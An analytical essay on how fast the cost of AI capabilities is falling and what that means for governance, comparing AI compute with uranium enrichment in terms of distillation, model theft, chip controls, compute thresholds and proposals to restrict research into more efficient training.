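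In September 2026 Epoch AI published a higher estimate, with the price of AI falling by a factor of 13 each year. According to Zhu, it measures the decline since 2023 in the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance, across all models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu could not check the estimate because the study's data on price per task include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs. Those data cannot show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell, and Zhu has withdrawn an earlier result on this question.

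The studies of the cheapest route are more relevant to someone who wants one particular capability and doesn't mind which model provides it. They also suggest that newly reached abilities get cheaper fastest. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest range.

Meanwhile, running the best available models has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because each new record took a larger model or more reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. On the science questions, scores improved about half as fast when the researchers held cost constant.

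Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues instead that models cost more per task because they now complete longer tasks. On the longest tasks that a leading model completes in half of its attempts, the model costs about 3% of what a person would, and that share has not increased. Even an expensive answer may therefore cost a government or a criminal group less than hiring experts.

A developer can also trade training costs against the cost of each use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* acknowledges that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough effort, spending more on each answer is often more efficient than further training. Other tasks remain out of reach however long the model works on them, and only more training helps. A smaller developer can therefore make up only part of its disadvantage by paying more for each use.

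### Open-weight models and distillation

The waiting times above apply to a developer that trains its own model. If a larger company publishes the parameters of a capable model, everyone else can skip the training and pay only for the computers to run it. Pilz and colleagues point out that the company cannot then recall the copies or control what people do with them. A rival that stole the parameters would also avoid the cost of training.

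Gundlach and colleagues cite two measurements from 2024 of how far open-weight models trailed the best closed models. One put the lag at about a year, and the other put it between a few months and a year. In their own data for November 2025, open models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models achieved most of the top scores, so the gap mattered mainly to users who needed the best performance. These figures come from benchmarks and could understate the gap if open models do better on tests than in ordinary work.

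A lag of a year is shorter than nearly all the waiting times for a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget, because the companies that publish strong models have budgets far larger than that. They do the expensive training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then use the models. The lag therefore depends on the decisions of a few companies as well as on technical progress, and it would lengthen if they stopped publishing their best models.

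Distillation is a cheaper way for a developer to train its own model. The developer collects the outputs of an existing model, the teacher, and trains a smaller one, the student, to imitate them. Because these outputs already contain much of what the teacher learned, the student needs far less compute to train. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, a Google language model, with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training compute.

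That is a saving of about 33 times. Better methods would take more than three years to save as much at a rate of 3 times a year, and about two years at 6 times a year. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of 6 times a year, while the figures of 16 and 60 include them, which may explain part of the gap. A distilled model can also stay below the training-compute thresholds in some AI regulations, although it does nearly everything its teacher does.

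DistilBERT is old and very small by current standards, so its 3% may not apply to today's most capable models. Somebody must also have paid to train the teacher, which is why distillation helps followers much more than leaders. The student's developer also needs many of the teacher's outputs. A company that sells online access to its model can refuse suspicious customers or limit their use, but it can't do this with a model whose parameters it has published.

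## Where the comparison between enrichment and AI holds and where it fails

Most writers who compare AI with nuclear technology focus on control. Governments have limited who enriches uranium, so perhaps they can also limit who trains the most capable models. Fewer compare the falling costs of the two technologies. Felix Choussat's *How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* (2025), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, is about falling costs, but it uses enrichment mainly as a contrast to AI.

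Choussat argues that the high cost of enrichment has let a handful of states keep control of most production, while AI will not stay expensive. He thinks cryptography is a better comparison. Until the 1970s, strong codes required special machines or mainframe computers that cost millions of dollars, so the US government could largely decide who had them. Academic researchers then published their own methods, personal computers became powerful enough to run them, and by about 2000 the government's controls had collapsed.

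Enrichment became cheaper, but the number of nuclear-armed states stayed small. The nuclear case is therefore an example of the trend that worries Choussat, with a better outcome than the essay predicts for AI.

### Who makes the comparison

The comparison usually likens computer chips to nuclear material. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) compare the two supply chains. Miners extract uranium ore and enrichment plants turn it into fuel or weapons material, while factories make chips and data centres use them to train models. Each step is slow, expensive and possible to monitor. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, because a chip functions like a centrifuge rather than the material that passes through it.

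Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", with licences, inspections and a record of where every chip is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the same comparison to support an international inspection agency and an agreement on secure chips.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some draw on the 1940s, when diplomats proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Others borrow ideas from deterrence or from the safety rules for nuclear power stations. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it supplies a vocabulary and warnings from failed policies, and makes bold proposals easier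 to discuss. This is a fair defence of the comparison as a source of ideas, but it can help predict how AI will spread only if the two technologies are alike in the ways that affect spread.

Several critics think enrichment and AI are not comparable. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that both technologies need scarce physical inputs but finds no other important similarity. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that better methods reduce the need for chips, and that people can copy knowledge and trained models indefinitely.

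The argument about cost has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some capability is dangerous in itself, however advanced everyone else's technology is.
2. The cost of reaching that capability keeps falling.
3. Controls that cover only those who can afford it today will therefore stop working.

### Is a capability dangerous in itself?

A 15-kiloton nuclear explosion destroys the middle of a city even if other countries have thousands of larger weapons. Inspectors with access to a country's uranium can also measure how close it is to a first weapon by weighing the uranium and testing its enrichment, though experts disagree about whether a first weapon needs 25 kg of U-235 or much less.

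The best candidate in AI is help with biological weapons. Choussat notes that groups wanting such weapons have often had money but lacked expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo may have spent millions of dollars producing anthrax, but it grew a harmless vaccine strain. A model with an expert's knowledge could have corrected the mistake, and it would be just as useful to the cult even if a large company had a better model. Hendrycks and colleagues believe attackers also have the advantage in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

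A powerful capability can spread widely and do more good than harm, as cryptography has, because strong codes mostly protect people. The ability to find software flaws could do more good or more harm, since it helps attackers exploit flaws and owners repair them. The premise therefore holds for only some AI capabilities, and each one needs its own argument.

AI also has far more uses than uranium. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, another LessWrong essay, observes that large amounts of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can therefore learn a great deal about a plant owner's intentions from a rise in enrichment from 5% to 90%. But an AI model that gets better at biology could be for medicine, weapons or both.

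AI Frontiers adds that AI's strategic value is "continuous, not binary", so there is no single moment when a country has it. This is a good objection to treating AI as a race with a finish line, but it weakens the premise less, because a model that improves gradually can still, at some point, enable a small group to do something it could not do before. Nobody can yet locate that point nearly as precisely as the IAEA's 25 kg, and governments do not agree that it exists, whereas few people doubted what nuclear weapons could do after Hiroshima.

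### Two very different rates of change

The resources needed have fallen in both fields, but at very different speeds. The price of a plant fell about 350-fold from K-25 to Kemp's small centrifuge plant, and that drop took from 1945 until at least the 1960s. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a fixed AI capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a 350-fold reduction takes two and a half years. At threefold a year, it takes a little over five.

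Governments have much less time to respond at this speed. The IAEA began work 12 years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature after 23 years. Even if the compute required fell only threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of more than 500,000 over 12 years. Progress may well slow before then. Enrichment became much more efficient once, when centrifuges replaced diffusion, and lasers have not yet brought another improvement of that size.

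Choussat also expects progress to slow, but the essay's own figures do not support its dates for the fall in cost. Its example is a model that can give expert advice in every field of science. A 2023 estimate put the compute needed to train such a model at 10³⁵ FLOP, about five billion times as much as GPT-4 took. Choussat expects the cost to reach single-digit millions of dollars by about 2040, but limits the total saving to 2.5 million-fold (250-fold from better chips multiplied by 10,000-fold from better methods).

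Sastry and colleagues assumed that a leading chip costs about $5.60 an hour to rent and runs at 30% of its top speed. At that price and speed, 10³⁵ FLOP would cost around $5 × 10¹⁷. If that cost fell 2.5 million-fold, it would still be about $200 billion. Choussat calls 10³⁵ an upper bound, so an expert model may need far less compute. The general argument still holds, but the essay gives little reason to expect cheap scientific expertise by any particular year.

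Civil demand pays for the improvement in both enrichment and AI. Power companies wanted cheaper reactor fuel, which kept centrifuge development going in countries that did not want a bomb. The commercial pressure is much stronger in AI because almost every developer gains from a better training method, whereas only a few enrichment companies ever gained from a better centrifuge. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data, so efficiency reduces their largest cost.

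### Copying a model

A country that wants a second bomb has to enrich more uranium, even if it already knows how, whereas a trained AI model can be copied for almost nothing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this difference among the main limits of the nuclear comparison, and it is probably the most important one.

The nearest nuclear equivalent to a stolen AI model is a stolen weapon design, but someone with the design would still have to do most of the work of building the weapon. Sastry and colleagues cite Kemp's research to show that countries with good information about nuclear weapons have often failed to build them. By contrast, somebody with moderate expertise can use a stolen model without repeating the training.

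The theft of an AI model is also harder to notice than the theft of enriched uranium, and it can't be reversed. Stolen uranium leaves the owner with less, which inspectors may notice, but the owner of a stolen model still has the original. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and Choussat recounts that within a week anyone could download it. Falling costs increase the risk of theft because more companies can then train a dangerous model, and a thief needs to find only the one with the weakest security.

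A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, but running thousands at once takes a large data centre. Controlling chips would therefore limit how many copies a thief could run, though it would do little against a group that needs only one copy as an expert adviser.

### Finding a small cluster

A smaller installation is harder to detect in both fields. The largest AI data centres are as conspicuous as K-25 was. One Amazon cloud campus beside a nuclear power station is designed for 960 megawatts. But on the assumptions Sastry and colleagues used, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 4,300 leading chips for three months. If the compute required fell a hundredfold, the run would need only 43 chips, which would fit in one room.

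Radiation matters less for detection than critics of the comparison often suggest. Border guards can detect uranium by its radiation and cannot detect chips that way, but other governments learned of Iran's plant at Natanz and Libya's centrifuge parts from informants and shipments, not from radiation. Chips leave a similar trail of orders, and their supply is more concentrated. According to Sastry and colleagues, each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of goods with civil and military uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

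Unlike uranium, a chip can also help to enforce the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could estimate their location from signal delays, and stop working if someone moves them to a forbidden country or fails to renew a licence. They accept that determined owners would defeat some of these measures.

The advantage lasts only while dangerous training needs specialised chips. In 2022 these were fewer than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules could target them without affecting almost anyone else. Sastry and colleagues warn that a developer could in principle link many gaming chips together instead, though this would be less efficient.

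### How long secrecy lasts

Centrifuge designs stayed secret for about 15 years, and AI companies have become more secretive too. Choussat notes that companies such as OpenAI no longer publish even a new model's parameter count, but expects the secrecy to delay rivals only until they find similar methods themselves.

The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging example. Hatz summarises work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the project despite its extreme security. Ord concluded that an AI project with equally strict security would still have rivals close behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping secrets from a superpower is unrealistic, and aim instead to keep dangerous models from terrorists. One reason they give is that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

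### What happens when more people have the capability

Most governments that could build a bomb chose not to, which is why only nine states have nuclear weapons, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Choussat attributes the treaty's success to its members' willingness to bomb the enrichment plants of countries that break the rules, but that threat does little to explain why Sweden and Brazil chose not to build a bomb.

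A government that holds back from building nuclear weapons usually has trade, allies or a reputation to protect, while a terrorist group has none of these and sanctions have little effect on it. Similar restraint might therefore hold for AI while only governments and large companies can afford a capability, but probably not once small groups can.

The number of holders matters even if nearly all are responsible. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing the capability in a given year, the chance that at least one of nine holders would do so is 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.9%. With 10,000 holders, it is more than 99.99%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real holders do not act independently, but the calculation shows why a good record with nine states is weak evidence about thousands of users.

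Efficiency also strengthens the leading AI developers, who may use their lead for defence. A country with a thousand warheads can deter an attack, but those warheads can't shield its cities if a new nuclear state attacks anyway. Sastry and colleagues think society will have to use the most powerful AI models to build defences, because many risky capabilities will eventually need so little compute that nobody can control access to it. Pilz and colleagues expect oversight of the largest developers to address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

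The argument's conclusion is therefore too simple. Controlling the leaders does eventually stop keeping a capability rare, but it may still have succeeded if the leaders and governments used the time to build defences. That is more plausible for software than for biology, because a software company can send out a fix in a day, while a new vaccine has to reach billions of people.

### Rules based on training compute

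Some laws already use training compute as a rough measure of danger. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, or change the threshold.

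A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues wrote that a training run of that size would cost at least $100 million, and their assumptions about chips imply about $520 million. On the same assumptions, a run at the European threshold would cost about $52 million. Only large companies spend that much on a single run, so a rule at this level does not affect universities and small firms.

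Training compute measures the effort put into a model rather than the danger of the result, so it is more like a plant's electricity use than its separative work. The separative work for one weapon is the same in any plant, but centrifuges do it with about a fiftieth of the electricity. If inspectors had visited only plants that used more than a million kWh a year, they would have missed a modern centrifuge plant making one weapon a year. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem because their thresholds are based on the product's mass and its share of U-235.

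To keep catching the same capability, a compute threshold has to fall as methods improve:

T = T₀ / gᵗ

T₀ is the original threshold, g is the factor by which the required compute falls each year, and t is the number of years. The table starts from a capability that needs exactly 10²⁵ FLOP and holds the price of computing constant.

| Years later | Threshold if g = 3 | Cost of that run | Threshold if g = 10 | Cost of that run |
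|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | $52 million | 10²⁵ | $52 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $17 million | 10²⁴ | $5.2 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $5.8 million | 10²³ | $520,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | $1.9 million | 10²² | $52,000 |

After three years at the faster rate, the rule would have to cover training runs that a university department could afford in order to keep covering the same capability. That would remove much of the appeal of compute rules, since Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of them altogether. If the threshold instead stays at 10²⁵, developers can reach the same capability with a thousandth of the compute without having to notify anyone, and distillation makes this even easier.

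A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. As budgets grow and chips get cheaper, more models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, including many that are well behind the leaders. A regulator that wants to examine only the newest capabilities should therefore raise the threshold, while one that worries about a particular dangerous capability should lower it. Sastry and colleagues advise reviewing such thresholds at least once a year, which can correct the number but cannot make it serve both purposes for long.

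Testing what a model can do avoids this problem, but a regulator has to know which models to test. Testing also requires a model that is at least partly trained, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts. Small developers may not test at all, and further training can give a model abilities it lacked when it was tested. Compute therefore still works reasonably well as a first filter for requiring the largest developers to test their models and report the results, but it gives very little assurance about models below the threshold.

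Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that better methods, smuggling and gaps in enforcement have already weakened export controls on chips. It therefore recommends several layers of control, including compute thresholds and limits on access to finished models.

### Proposals to slow efficiency research

Some people want to slow the fall in cost itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the most advanced AI work, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would cap training compute and restrict research into more efficient methods. Without the research restrictions, the cap would have to keep falling as methods became more efficient.

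The benefit could be substantial. If restrictions reduced the yearly saving from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would wait 4.2 years instead of two for an existing capability. A milder policy would allow the research but stop the results from spreading. One commenter on the LessWrong post *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* finds it plausible that governments will come to treat efficient training methods as national security secrets.

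Restrictions on AI research would be harder to enforce than restrictions on enrichment. Researchers can test many ideas on a few chips, so a ban would have to cover ordinary laboratories and published papers. Governments have mostly left basic laser research alone and concentrated on people who apply it to uranium, but AI research has no equivalent material to mark where general computer science becomes dangerous. Supporters of restrictions reply that stopping large companies would be enough, because most progress depends on them and independent researchers would advance slowly. That may be true of methods that can be shown to work only at great scale, but stopping large companies would not prevent a discovery that needs only a few chips.

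A restriction in one country would also do little if its rivals carried on. They already have good reasons to look for better methods, and a shortage of chips gives them another. An agreement would have to include at least the United States and China, and each would need a way to check the other's laboratories. One discouraging precedent is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, which the Soviet Union rejected because it expected the plan to preserve American dominance.

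Slower efficiency gains would delay useful applications along with dangerous ones, and would weaken the leaders' ability to build defences. The *Draconian measures* essay raises the more serious objection that a government with enough power over computing to enforce such rules could use it to entrench itself permanently. That danger is greatest for a rule that covers everyone's computers. It is much smaller if a few large companies merely keep their best methods secret, but such secrecy would also cause the shortest delay.
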